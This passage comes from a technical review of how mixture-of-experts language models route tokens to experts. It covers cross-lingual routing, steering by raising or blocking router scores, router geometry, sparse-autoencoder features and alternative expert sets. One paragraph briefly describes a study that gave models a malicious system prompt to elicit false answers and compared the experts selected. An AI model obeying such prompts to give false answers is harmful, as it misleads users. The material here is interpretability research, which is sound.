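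The models also did better on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to their routing for English. The correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, but only −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. A language with more training data could have both higher accuracy and more English-like routing, even if neither caused the other. Accuracy can also be noisy. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for the experts behind a fact by comparing languages in which a model does and doesn't know it, and reports significantly more variation between repeated runs in languages with little training data.

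### Raising the scores of chosen experts

Bandarkar and colleagues changed the router scores to test for causation, not just correlation. They first looked for experts that run on a larger share of tokens in English mathematics problems than in general English text, for example at least 30 percentage points larger. They then raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the model solved mathematics problems in other languages. They did the same with medical experts and medical questions.

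Their soft intervention adds a multiple of the standard deviation of all the scores at that layer, usually half of it:

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sd}(s)$$

Their hard intervention sets the expert's score to the highest score in the layer, plus or minus a tiny random number. In the four-expert example, the scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, with a standard deviation of 1.16. A soft intervention with $\lambda = 0.5$ adds 0.58, which brings the third expert into the set but not the fourth, whose score rises only to −0.42. A hard intervention on the fourth expert forces it into the set with about half the weight, however low its original score.

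| Task and model | Intervention | Experts raised | Accuracy outside English | Change in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-30B-A3B | soft | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | −0.4 |
| Mathematics, Phi-3.5-MoE | soft | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | −2.4 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-20b | hard | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | −0.4 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-30B-A3B | hard | 23 | 68.2% → 69.1% | +0.7 |
| Medicine, Phi-3.5-MoE | soft | 2 | 57.8% → 58.8% | 0.0 |
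| Medicine, gpt-oss-20b | soft | 6 | 63.8% → 64.5% | −0.9 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. Accuracy on the mathematics test rose in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and language and fell in 5. Results for single languages are less reliable because each has only 250 questions. In gpt-oss-20b, Swahili (+9.6 points) and German (+7.6) account for two thirds of the total gain. Bandarkar and colleagues also tuned the threshold and strength for each model, so the gains are somewhat inflated unless the tuning used different questions.

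Raising scores in layers just outside the middle range reduced accuracy, as did random interventions and attempts to suppress experts, so the benefit depends on which experts the intervention favors and in which layers. The benefit also mostly disappears in English, where the router may already select these experts when they are useful.

Unlike the comparison of translations, this intervention keeps the text and changes the routing. It shows that favoring mathematics experts can improve answers in Swahili, but it doesn't establish why. Swahili answers may have been worse because the language had switched those experts off, but extra help from them could also compensate for a problem elsewhere in the model. Bandarkar and colleagues give the first explanation, and the weak results in English fit it.

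Measuring the fixed-routing effect would address this more directly, but the effect is hard to define for a translation. Each token in the new text has to be given the expert set of the corresponding token in the old text, and the tokens of a Swahili sentence don't match those of its English original one to one.

Chen, Cai and colleagues intervened in the opposite direction, by blocking experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They identified experts that run mainly on one language and set their scores to minus one billion, so that the router had to select others. They then tested the model on mathematics problems in eight languages, each time blocking the experts for the language being tested.

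| Layers with blocked experts | Accuracy | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking the experts of other languages lowered average accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the larger losses are specific to the language. Most of the early-layer loss comes from Swahili, where accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8%, and Bengali, where it fell from 84.8% to 53.6%. The late layers affect the choice of language more than the ability to solve the problem. Blocking the late French experts reduced the share of answers in French from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy on the French problems rose slightly.

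The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because those layers contain fewer language-specific experts to block. Blocking the same number of experts in each group of layers would make the comparison fairer.

### A supplied document or an instruction

*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the hard intervention that Bandarkar and colleagues adopted. One of Fayyaz and colleagues' aims was to make models faithful, by which they mean relying on a supplied document when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

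To find suitable experts, they took questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short Wikipedia passages, and ran each question with and without its passage. They compared routing only on the tokens of the question, which are the same in both prompts. For each expert, they calculated the difference between its selection rates:

$$\Delta_i = p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}$$

If an expert runs on 30% of question tokens with the passage and 18% without it, $\Delta_i$ is 0.12.

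This is a cleaner pairing than a translation, but adding the passage also moves the question to a later position and introduces many related words. An irrelevant passage of the same length would show how much of the difference comes from having any text before the question. A passage on the same subject that doesn't contain the answer would be a stricter control.

Changing an instruction is another way to keep the question constant. *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?* (2026) compares expert selection on the same questions under a normal system prompt and a malicious one that encouraged false answers. It keeps only the cases in which the answer changed from factual to non-factual, and finds that selection rates differed most in the higher layers. But true and false answers contain different words, which can themselves lead to different experts. Keeping only the successful cases also leaves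 out questions where the malicious prompt switched experts without making the answer false. Comparing the experts selected when the model predicts the first answer token, across all the questions, would avoid both problems.

Fayyaz and colleagues used the differences in selection rates to steer the models. They first converted the scores to log-probabilities, which subtracts the same number from every score and so doesn't affect the selection. They then gave the experts with the most positive differences a score just above the highest in the layer, which forced them into the expert set, and gave those with the most negative differences a score just below the lowest.

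They measured how often each model's answer followed the document, on five benchmarks and a control.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contradict each other | 28% → 45% | 74% → 88% | 40% → 45% |
| Document lacks the answer | 47% → 59% | 37% → 43% | 26% → 38% |
| Altered facts, FaithEval | 52% → 57% | 35% → 42% | 68% → 70% |
| Altered facts, CF-TriviaQA | 81% → 85% | 52% → 64% | 82% → 82% |
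| Altered facts, MQuAKE | 81% → 97% | 83% → 97% | 97% → 94% |
| Control, MCTest | 95% → 95% | 95% → 98% | 84% → 83% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b improved on all five benchmarks. OLMoE's results were weaker, with no gain on one benchmark and a loss on another. A model could do better on the first two benchmarks simply by becoming more willing to report a contradiction or a missing answer, but that wouldn't help it on tasks that require repeating an altered fact. Steering did little damage to ordinary question answering on the control, MCTest, but those questions are also about supplied stories. Questions without a document would test whether steering makes a model worse at using what it learned in training.

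These results show that changing which experts run can make answers more faithful, but not that a document normally influences the answer through those experts. The document might raise an expert's selection rate from 18% to 30%, whereas steering forces the expert to run on every token. Such a large change can have effects that the document never produces through that expert.

The experts are also chosen based on routing on the question, while steering acts on the answer as well. Wang and colleagues found that routing on a prompt doesn't predict routing on the text the model then generates. An expert that runs more often when the model reads a question may therefore have little to do with how the model normally writes the answer.

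Unlike a translation, the question has the same tokens in both prompts, so a researcher could test the effect of the expert switches directly. The researcher would give the model both the passage and the question, but route each question token to the experts it used without the passage. If the model then answered from memory instead of from the passage, the switches on those tokens would be necessary for its use of the passage. If it still followed the passage, the passage could be affecting the answer through attention, through the original experts' response to the new hidden states, or through switches at other tokens.

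## Tracing router scores to internal features and earlier components

Editing a text can change which experts the router selects. However, the router receives a hidden state rather than the text itself, and an edit usually changes thousands of numbers in that state at once. Because most routers are linear, a researcher can calculate exactly which part of the change affected the selection at one layer. It is harder to find out what that part represents and where in the network it came from.

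### The directions that affect a selection

As before, $w_i$ is expert $i$'s row of the router's weight matrix and $x$ is the hidden state that the router receives. The gap between two experts' scores is

$$s_j - s_i = (w_j - w_i) \cdot x + b_j - b_i$$

If a vector $u$ is at right angles to every difference $w_j - w_i$, adding it to $x$ leaves every gap unchanged:

$$(w_j - w_i) \cdot (x + u) + b_j - b_i = s_j - s_i$$

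The expert set and the softmax weights depend only on these gaps, so adding $u$ changes neither. It can still change the layer's output, because the selected experts process all of $x$. $N$ experts have at most $N - 1$ independent gaps, so the choice of experts in one layer depends on at most 31 of the hidden state's 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and at most 127 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Labzin and colleagues isolate these dimensions by subtracting the average expert vector from every row of the router's matrix.

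Normalisation complicates this. Let $h$ be the hidden state before normalisation, $r$ the root mean square of its entries, and $\gamma$ a vector of learned scale factors. With the usual kind of normalisation, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{w_i \cdot (\gamma \odot h)}{r} + b_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every entry of $h$ affects $r$, so a change that would otherwise have no effect on the router can still shrink or stretch the scores. Suppose such a change raises $r$ by 25% in the earlier four-expert example. Without biases, the scores fall from 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0 to 1.6, 1.2, 1.12 and −0.8. The router selects the same two experts, but their weights move from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.60 and 0.40. With biases, even the selection can change. If 0.5 of the third expert's 1.4 came from its bias, its new score would be 1.22, and it would replace the second expert.

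An edit that leaves one router's scores unchanged can still change which experts later layers select. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the edited layer's scores the same by removing the part of the edit that lies along that layer's expert vectors. The paper notes that later layers are nonlinear and can carry the edit into directions that affect later routers. At selected later layers, the method compares the hidden state with the one from an unedited run and removes the part of the difference that would change the scores. This preserves both the expert sets and their routing weights at those layers, but it also changes the experts' input. Imposing the original expert sets, as in the fixed-routing runs described earlier, does not alter that input.

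Load balancing influences which directions in the hidden state affect expert selection. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which all hidden states share a common direction. They prove that a router trained only to balance the load will give every expert nearly the same score along that direction, so the shared direction has almost no effect on selection. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike in deeper layers, and the router responds less to what they share. Wang and colleagues did not find this pattern in two models trained without the extra load-balancing loss term.

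### What the visible part contains

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) uses this geometry to split each hidden state into a router-visible part, which is its projection onto the space spanned by the expert vectors, and a router-blind part, which is the remainder. The visible part is slightly larger than necessary because it can include a direction that raises all the scores equally and so doesn't change the selection. The paper's formula has no normalisation step, so the guarantee that the blind part cannot affect the selection holds for the hidden state after normalisation.

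They studied both parts in six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, on about 2 million tokens of web text. They mainly used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values, to predict which expert had the highest score at the current layer and at the next one.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy for the current layer | Accuracy for the next layer |
|---|---|---|
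| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% accuracy on the visible part mainly confirms that the calculation works, because a linear probe on that part can reproduce the router itself. The blind part cannot affect the current selection, but a probe on it still predicts the selection 67% of the time because the two parts of the hidden state are correlated. A successful probe therefore does not prove that the router uses the information the probe found.

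Ye and colleagues interpret the right-hand column as a hand-off, in which experts turn the blind part into the visible part for the next router. The probes don't test this. The next router has different expert vectors, and most of the hidden state carries over from layer to layer, so much of what the next router responds to may already be in the current blind part before any expert runs.

They also report that language, token identity and position are mainly encoded in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This fits Bandarkar and colleagues' finding that routing differs least between languages in the middle of the network. The comparison is uneven, though, because in gpt-oss-20b the visible part has at most 32 dimensions and the blind part at least 2,848. Comparing the visible part with a random 32-dimensional part of the hidden state would be fairer, since the random part might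 also carry little information about language.

Ye and colleagues ran no intervention on any of the models, but their paper describes one predictive result as "causal validation". Probes that used only the 2% of hidden-state entries with the largest average size predicted the top expert with roughly 30% to 80% accuracy, depending on the model and layer, while probes that used random entries reached a few per cent. A causal test would keep those largest entries, replace the others with values from another token, and recompute the scores to see whether the same expert came first. The paper also leaves open what changing the visible part would do to the output.

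### Paths through several layers

The paper's title refers to the sequence, or path, of top-scoring experts that a token passes through. Tokens that share a whole path tend to have related meanings, even though an individual expert processes tokens with many unrelated meanings. On a path through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese word for blood lipids. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon followed different paths in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times.

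Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, and the sample had only 10 million tokens. Two tokens that share a path must have had similar visible parts at nine layers in a row, so we should expect some resemblance between them. The resemblance is in meaning rather than spelling, which is more surprising. When Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by their visible parts instead, a sample of ten tokens from one group contained 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind parts. Nearly all the groups of both kinds were interpretable. A random subspace of the same size would again be a useful control, because a small subspace may lose the details that distinguish one token from another.

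Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) supplied the missing intervention in *What MoE Routing Controls*. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they added 8 to the score of one chosen expert per layer and let the router select the other seven. When they routed the colon of a type annotation along the clock-time path, the share of digits in the generated text rose to 79%, from 9% in the unmodified model. With a path of random experts, it was 2%. They report a 44-fold increase over the random path, but the increase over the unmodified model is about ninefold.

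Paths for topics had weaker effects. A path that Athmaram and colleagues built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about 7 times as likely as a random path did. A path for money raised the probability of money words 3.6-fold, but the model didn't write more of them. Digits may persist because each digit makes another more likely. Forcing the digit path for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%.

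These experiments show that the experts on a path can push the output toward a format or topic. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the router selects the path on its own, because the added 8 gave the chosen expert about 96% of the total weight, while a top-scoring expert normally gets about 42%. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight of the religion experts to 0.42, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share for each of the eight experts, the effect disappeared.

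### Dividing a score among earlier components

The visible part doesn't show which component of the network produced it. Since the residual stream is a running sum, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, divide each router score among the terms of that sum:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{r} \sum_c w_i \cdot (\gamma \odot c)$$

Here $c$ runs over the token embedding (the vector that represents the token before the first layer), the outputs of the attention layers so far, and the outputs of the earlier expert layers. Li and colleagues compute $r$ from the complete hidden state and use the same value for every component, so the contributions add up exactly to the score. An attention layer's contribution can be divided among its heads, and an expert layer's among its selected experts.

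Suppose two experts compete for the last place in the set:

| Component | Contribution to A's score | Contribution to B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attention layers | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Earlier expert layers | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The embedding makes the largest contribution to both scores but doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to each. Without the earlier expert layers' contribution, A would score 0.7 and B 1.2, so the router would select B. Li and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across all the experts in a layer, which is zero when it adds the same amount to every score. This variance only roughly indicates which components change the selection. It can be high because a component lowers the scores of experts that were far from selection anyway, and a component with low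 variance can still decide a near tie.

They applied the method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using up to 5,000 passages of web text cut to 32 tokens. The token embedding mattered most in the first layers, and its influence fell quickly with depth. After those layers, earlier expert layers usually had more influence than attention layers. OLMoE's results were nearly the same on a set of mathematics problems. Passages this short may understate the role of attention, because attention has more text to draw on in a long document.

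A few experts influenced routers far beyond the next layer. In OLMoE, these included expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4, counting layers and experts from zero. Both had their greatest influence around layer 6. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 in layer 2 influenced routers through the rest of the network, while expert 68 in layer 1 mainly affected the next layer.

Li and colleagues count positive contributions as promoting an expert and negative ones as inhibiting it, and they report that attention layers in OLMoE mostly inhibit. This conflicts with their point about equal contributions. If a component adds −0.5 to A's score and −0.3 to B's, both contributions are negative, but B's score rises relative to A's. Subtracting the component's average contribution first would show which experts it favors.

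### Removing a contribution and removing an expert

To check whether variance predicts changes in routing, Li and colleagues removed each layer 1 expert's contribution from the router scores in layers 5, 10 and 15 of OLMoE. They then measured how many places the eight top-ranked experts moved on average. Removing expert 9's contribution reordered the experts in all three layers far more than removing any other expert's. Across the layer 1 experts, the correlation between variance and reordering was 0.595 for layer 5, 0.708 for layer 10 and 0.580 for layer 15.

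The average movement in rank can be larger when experts are only reordered than when one is replaced. If the first and second experts trade places, the average is 0.25 places, although the expert set stays the same. If the eighth and ninth trade places, one expert replaces another, but the average is only 0.125. The share of expert sets that changed would have measured switching more directly.

*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) gives routers a second input besides the hidden state, an explicit record called the routing state. Removing the routing state's contribution to the scores changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of routing decisions in SmolLM2 and 69.9% in Gemma. The test held the hidden state fixed and did not rerun later layers, so it measures the routing state's direct effect on each selection.

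Removing an expert's output and rerunning the model measures the output's total effect on later expert selection, while subtracting its contribution from a later router's scores measures the effect along a single path. In OLMoE, the output of expert 9 in layer 1 enters the residual stream, where it can change the outputs of every later attention layer and expert. Those changes also affect the router scores in layer 10. Subtracting expert 9's contribution from those scores leaves the changes in place, whereas rerunning the model without expert 9's output removes them.

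When Li and colleagues removed expert 9's contribution to the scores but kept the original outputs of the expert layers, the unusually strong influence of layer 1 disappeared and that of layer 4 remained. When they instead set expert 9's output to zero, both disappeared. The strong influence of layer 4 therefore depended on expert 9, which decomposing the scores alone could not have shown.

They also set the output of expert 14 in layer 4 to zero, and the influence of layer 1 became faint. They conclude that the two experts must be active together to have a strong effect on later routing. The formula suggests a more specific explanation. Layer 1 runs before layer 4, so its output stayed the same. The later routers' weights are also fixed, so only $r$ can have changed. Removing expert 14's output must have made the later hidden states longer, directly or through the layers in between, which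 shrank every other component's contribution. Without biases, a larger $r$ doesn't change the order of the scores, so the fainter influence is not in itself evidence that layer 1 had less effect on which experts the later routers selected.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

The output of a layer is a convenient unit for calculation, but it mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

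$$x \approx b + \sum_f z_f \, d_f$$

Each direction $d_f$ is a feature, and $z_f$ is its strength for the current token. Training minimises the approximation error while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as words for physical injuries.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used these features to explain which tokens go to which expert. For gpt-oss-20b, they used existing autoencoders with 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active per token. For OLMoE, they trained their own with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active. All these autoencoders take the hidden state before the attention block as input, but the router receives it after attention and normalisation, so the features leave out whatever attention adds in that layer.

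For each expert, the method estimates how much each feature helps it into the expert set. Let $m_i$ be the gap between expert $i$'s score and the score it must beat to be selected. The estimated effect of feature $f$ is

$$c_{if} = z_f \, d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i$$

where $\nabla_x m_i$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the gap changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. If $z_f$ is 4 and $d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i$ is 0.05, then $c_{if}$ is 0.2, so removing the feature should narrow the gap by about 0.2. If the expert was ahead by only 0.1, it should drop out. Lasy and colleagues average the positive effects over tokens that go to the expert, subtract the average over tokens that don't, and rank the features by the result. They assign each feature to at most one expert.

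Lasy and colleagues estimate these ablation effects without removing a feature from the hidden state and rerunning the router. They note that the estimate ignores the autoencoder's error and the possibility that removing a feature might change which other expert's score the expert must exceed to be selected. A gradient can also predict the effect of a large change poorly. The direct test would subtract $z_f d_f$ from the hidden state, rerun the layer, and check whether the expert was deselected more often than after subtracting a vector of the same length for another active feature.

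They instead tested the features by training a linear classifier for each expert to predict from the active features whether the router had selected it. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted selections that are correct) and recall (the share of actual selections that are correctly predicted). The average F1 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b was 0.73, compared with 0.30 for a lookup table based on the current token and 0.59 for a probe on the 128 largest entries of the hidden state. Across the five layers they tested, the feature classifiers' average ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. It was lowest at layer 16, where the hidden-state probe scored higher.

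The 0.73 shows that a limited set of features retains much of the information about routing, but not that the router responds to those features. They could predict the selection without affecting it, just as Ye and colleagues' probes could predict the selection from the blind part, which cannot affect it.

The next test was whether the features help produce useful descriptions of when the router selects an expert. A language model wrote a description for each expert from examples for its 45 highest-ranked features. A second language model used the description to predict which of 100 new passages contained tokens sent to that expert, and 15 of them did. The average F1 was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26, and the lookup table scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively.

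In gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on autoencoders with 64 active features had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. For a typical expert, this means finding about 10 of the 15 passages and wrongly accepting about 11 of the other 85. The descriptions are clearly better than chance but leave much of the selection unexplained. The test may also be easier than it looks, because the other 85 passages contain no tokens that went to the expert. An expert processes about one token in eight, so such passages are probably unusual. Distinguishing tokens within a passage would be harder.

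### Whether experts specialise in one domain

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert handles a collection of narrow and mostly unrelated topics, which they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. For example, they describe one expert in gpt-oss-20b as covering injuries, electronic components and the endings of brand names. They contrast this with the domain specialisation hypothesis, suggested by the name "expert", in which experts divide the work by subject, with one for medicine and another for law.

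To compare the hypotheses, they sorted feature descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's top 20 features fell into. The average was 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert devoted to one narrow topic would have all 20 in one cluster, while 20 features assigned at random to equally large clusters would fall into about 16.6.

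Each expert's features are therefore far more varied than they would be if the expert covered a single topic, but apparently less varied than a random selection. The random figure would be lower if the clusters had unequal sizes, so shuffling the actual features among the experts would give a better baseline. Some clusters may also be related. A medical expert could have features for anatomy, diseases and drugs in three different clusters, so a count of 11 is stronger evidence against narrow specialists than against broad ones.

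Mixtral's developers found no obvious relation between a text's topic and the experts it used. Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis in gpt-oss-20b with 10 million tokens from 16 collections, including scientific papers, legal texts and code. For most experts, the mix of collections among the tokens they received was close to the mix in the full sample, although a few received a much higher proportion from particular collections.

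Load balancing makes this unsurprising. If the load is even, each expert in gpt-oss-20b processes an eighth of all tokens, so an expert couldn't handle only medicine unless an eighth of the text were medical. Lasy and colleagues add that unrelated topics may share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together. This argument is theoretical, and they haven't tested it by changing how a model is trained.

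The main evidence for narrow specialists comes from models with many more experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected all 8,192 experts in a small model built to make specialisation easy to see. It has 1,024 experts per layer, and each can add only a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state. The ten words that an expert promoted most belonged to a single category, such as European capitals or words for time, for only about 15% of the experts. About 65% were moderately mixed.

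Ternovtsii and Bilak also classified experts by the words they promote, whereas Lasy and colleagues classified them by the tokens they receive. An expert that received tokens on many topics but did the same thing to all of them, such as completing a compound noun, would look specialised only when classified by its output.

Differences in scoring also explain some of the disagreement. Herbst, Wermter and Lee argued in 2026 that experts are interpretable specialists and reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most of the experts they described. Half of the examples in their test were positive, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. In the stricter test by Lasy and colleagues, the same method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

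Wang and colleagues argue that the router only reflects similarities already present in the hidden states, so they object to treating specialisation as a property of the experts. This explains how related tokens end up with the same expert, but the expert's role still matters because the experts and the hidden states develop together in training.

This is consistent with the earlier evidence that some experts matter especially for a language or for mathematics, because an expert can be important for Swahili and still process mostly other text. To find out whether such an expert has one function or several, a researcher could replace it on tokens from unrelated topics and compare the effects on the output. Similar effects would suggest that the expert has one function across topics rather than several.

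## Forcing a different set of experts on the same input

A researcher can test the choice of experts by itself by keeping the text the same, forcing a different set of experts at one layer, and then running the rest of the model. This prevents differences in the text from confounding the result. The researcher still has to decide which sets to try and how to recognise a better output.

### Sampling alternative sets

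Yoon and colleagues had each model solve problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept one correct solution for each of 100 problems. They then ran the model over these solutions. At each token, they replaced the standard set of experts (the one the router selects) with 32 alternative sets, one at a time.

To draw an alternative set, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores, added Gumbel noise to each score, and selected the top $k$ again. This is equivalent to picking experts one by one from those remaining, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so high-scoring experts still appear most often. In the earlier four-expert layer, with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, the method would return the router's own pair about 40% of the time and replace the second expert with the third about 36% of the time.

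Each alternative has as many experts as the standard set, so it needs the same amount of computation. Yoon and colleagues recomputed the weights for each set. They scored a set by the probability it gave to the realised token, meaning the token that actually comes next in the correct solution. Finally, they grouped the tokens by the average of this probability over the 32 alternatives. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

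| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the standard set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best of the 33 sets | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Standard set is the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

On fragile tokens, the gap was 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in a middle layer. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger in the last layer because no later router can correct a poor choice. The gap was also close to 20 points on two other sets of competition problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the last layers of the other models, it was 11.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

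These results show that changing the experts for just one token in one layer can substantially change the output. Yoon and colleagues go further and argue that the router chooses well on confident tokens but is uninformative on fragile ones, where the model contains better sets of experts that the router does not select.

### The standard set compared with chance

A rate of 0.8% sounds terrible, but even a good router would rarely have the best of 33 sets. If the sets were interchangeable, the standard one would come first 3.0% of the time, in the top five 15.2% of the time, and in the top ten 30.3% of the time. On fragile tokens in the last layer, the rates were as follows:

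| | Best | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3.0% | 15.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.8% | 10.5% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.8% | 23.7% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.6% | 5.1% | 26.2% |
| OLMoE | 6.4% | 27.8% | 59.0% |

Only DeepSeek-V2-Lite is below chance in all three columns. In the other models, the standard set reaches the top ten more often than a random set, so it carries some information. In the first and middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, it also reaches the top five more often than chance.

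The way Yoon and colleagues drew the alternatives may explain why the standard set so seldom comes first in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The standard set is chosen without noise, and each alternative departs from it in a random direction. If half of these departures help and half hurt, there will nearly always be some among the 32 alternatives that beat the standard set and some that do worse, so it would rarely come first or last. Reporting how often the standard set came last would test this explanation.

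The alternatives also depend on the router, since they come from its 32 highest-scoring experts and favor those near the top. The comparison therefore tests only how well the router ranks experts it already rates highly. (In gpt-oss-20b, the pool includes all 32 experts in each layer.) The router's scores are clearly useful overall, since *Awakening Dormant Experts* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 86.4% to 75.2% when it was made to use random experts.

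The 51.9% on confident tokens is equally weak evidence that the router chooses well there. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that these tokens are an undemanding test, because every set of experts gives the realised token a very high probability. They also ran the models in bfloat16, which is coarse enough that several sets could tie for first place.

### Choosing the best set in hindsight

The gap is the difference between the standard set and the best of 33, and the best of many is usually well above average. Suppose all 33 sets are equally good overall, but their probabilities for any given token vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 33 would then exceed the average by about 21 points. The observed gap of 20.4 points could therefore arise even if no set was predictably better than the standard one.

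The best set really does give that token a higher probability, so this is not measurement error. But identifying that set requires the next token, which is not available to the router. A fairer measure of the router is the difference between the standard set and the average alternative. Yoon and colleagues report that these two track each other closely at all levels of confidence.

In *Beyond Routing*, Li (2026) directly tested whether a model can find such improvements without hindsight. The test kept OLMoE's expert sets and changed only the weights of the eight selected experts. The best choice in hindsight was to give all the weight to one expert, which lowered the prediction loss by 0.020. The router gave that expert its highest score only 17.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

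Li then trained several small networks to predict the best choice, but none generalised to new text. One failed even when it could see the text that followed. A gain available in hindsight may therefore be unachievable in practice. However, better predictors could exist, and choosing weights is a different problem from choosing sets of experts. Li also warns that running several alternatives in one batch can create small numerical differences, so he ran each one separately.

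### Grouping and scoring the tokens

Yoon and colleagues grouped tokens by the probabilities that the alternative sets produced, and this grouping partly determines the size of the gaps. If the alternatives average more than 90%, the best one is less than 10 points above that average. Fragile tokens leave much more room for improvement.

Odds have no such ceiling. On fragile tokens, the best set raises the odds of the realised token from 0.67 to 1.54, a factor of 2.3. The factor is also 2.3 on ambiguous tokens and about 2 on confident ones. These factors are rough, especially the last, because they come from averaged and rounded probabilities. They still suggest that the choice of experts affects the model's scores by similar amounts on easy and hard tokens, and that the same change in score moves a probability near 50% more than one near 100%. Difficulty still matters in practice, because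 a change from 99.6% to 99.8% will hardly ever alter the text.

The realised token is also an imperfect measure of correctness. A sentence in a solution might begin with "So" or "Thus", each with a probability of 40%, and either could lead to the right answer. If the solution used "So", a set that raised the probability of "So" to 60% would score 20 points higher without improving the reasoning. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the realised token was a lucky sample. The measure is also biased in the other direction, because the model wrote the solutions with its standard sets, so the text contains more of the tokens that those sets favour.

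Measuring final answers avoids the problem. In *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the top five experts in every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and drew the other three at random from those ranked 6th to 32nd. On 79 competition problems that the model already solved reliably, its success rate fell by only 0.1%. The probabilities of single tokens can evidently differ a lot without affecting the answer, at least while the top five experts stay in place.

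On 13 problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts, random experts led to at least one correct answer for four problems, while choosing words more randomly did so for only one. On GPQA-Diamond, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 85.4% to 91.9%, but this is harder to interpret because each question has four options, so more varied guessing would also raise it. When a separate model picked one of the 32 answers, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 62.6%. Chen and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that other experts can lead to correct answers the model would otherwise miss, but they tried many sets of experts and don't show which one a router should have chosen.

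### The missing training signal

Yoon and colleagues trace the router's failures to how developers train it. Let $C$ be the loss for one token, $y$ the layer's output, and $g_j$ the weight of expert $j$. If the weights of the selected experts sum to one, the derivative of the loss with respect to an expert's score is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j \, \nabla_y C \cdot \bigl(E_j(x) - y\bigr) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin S \end{cases}$$

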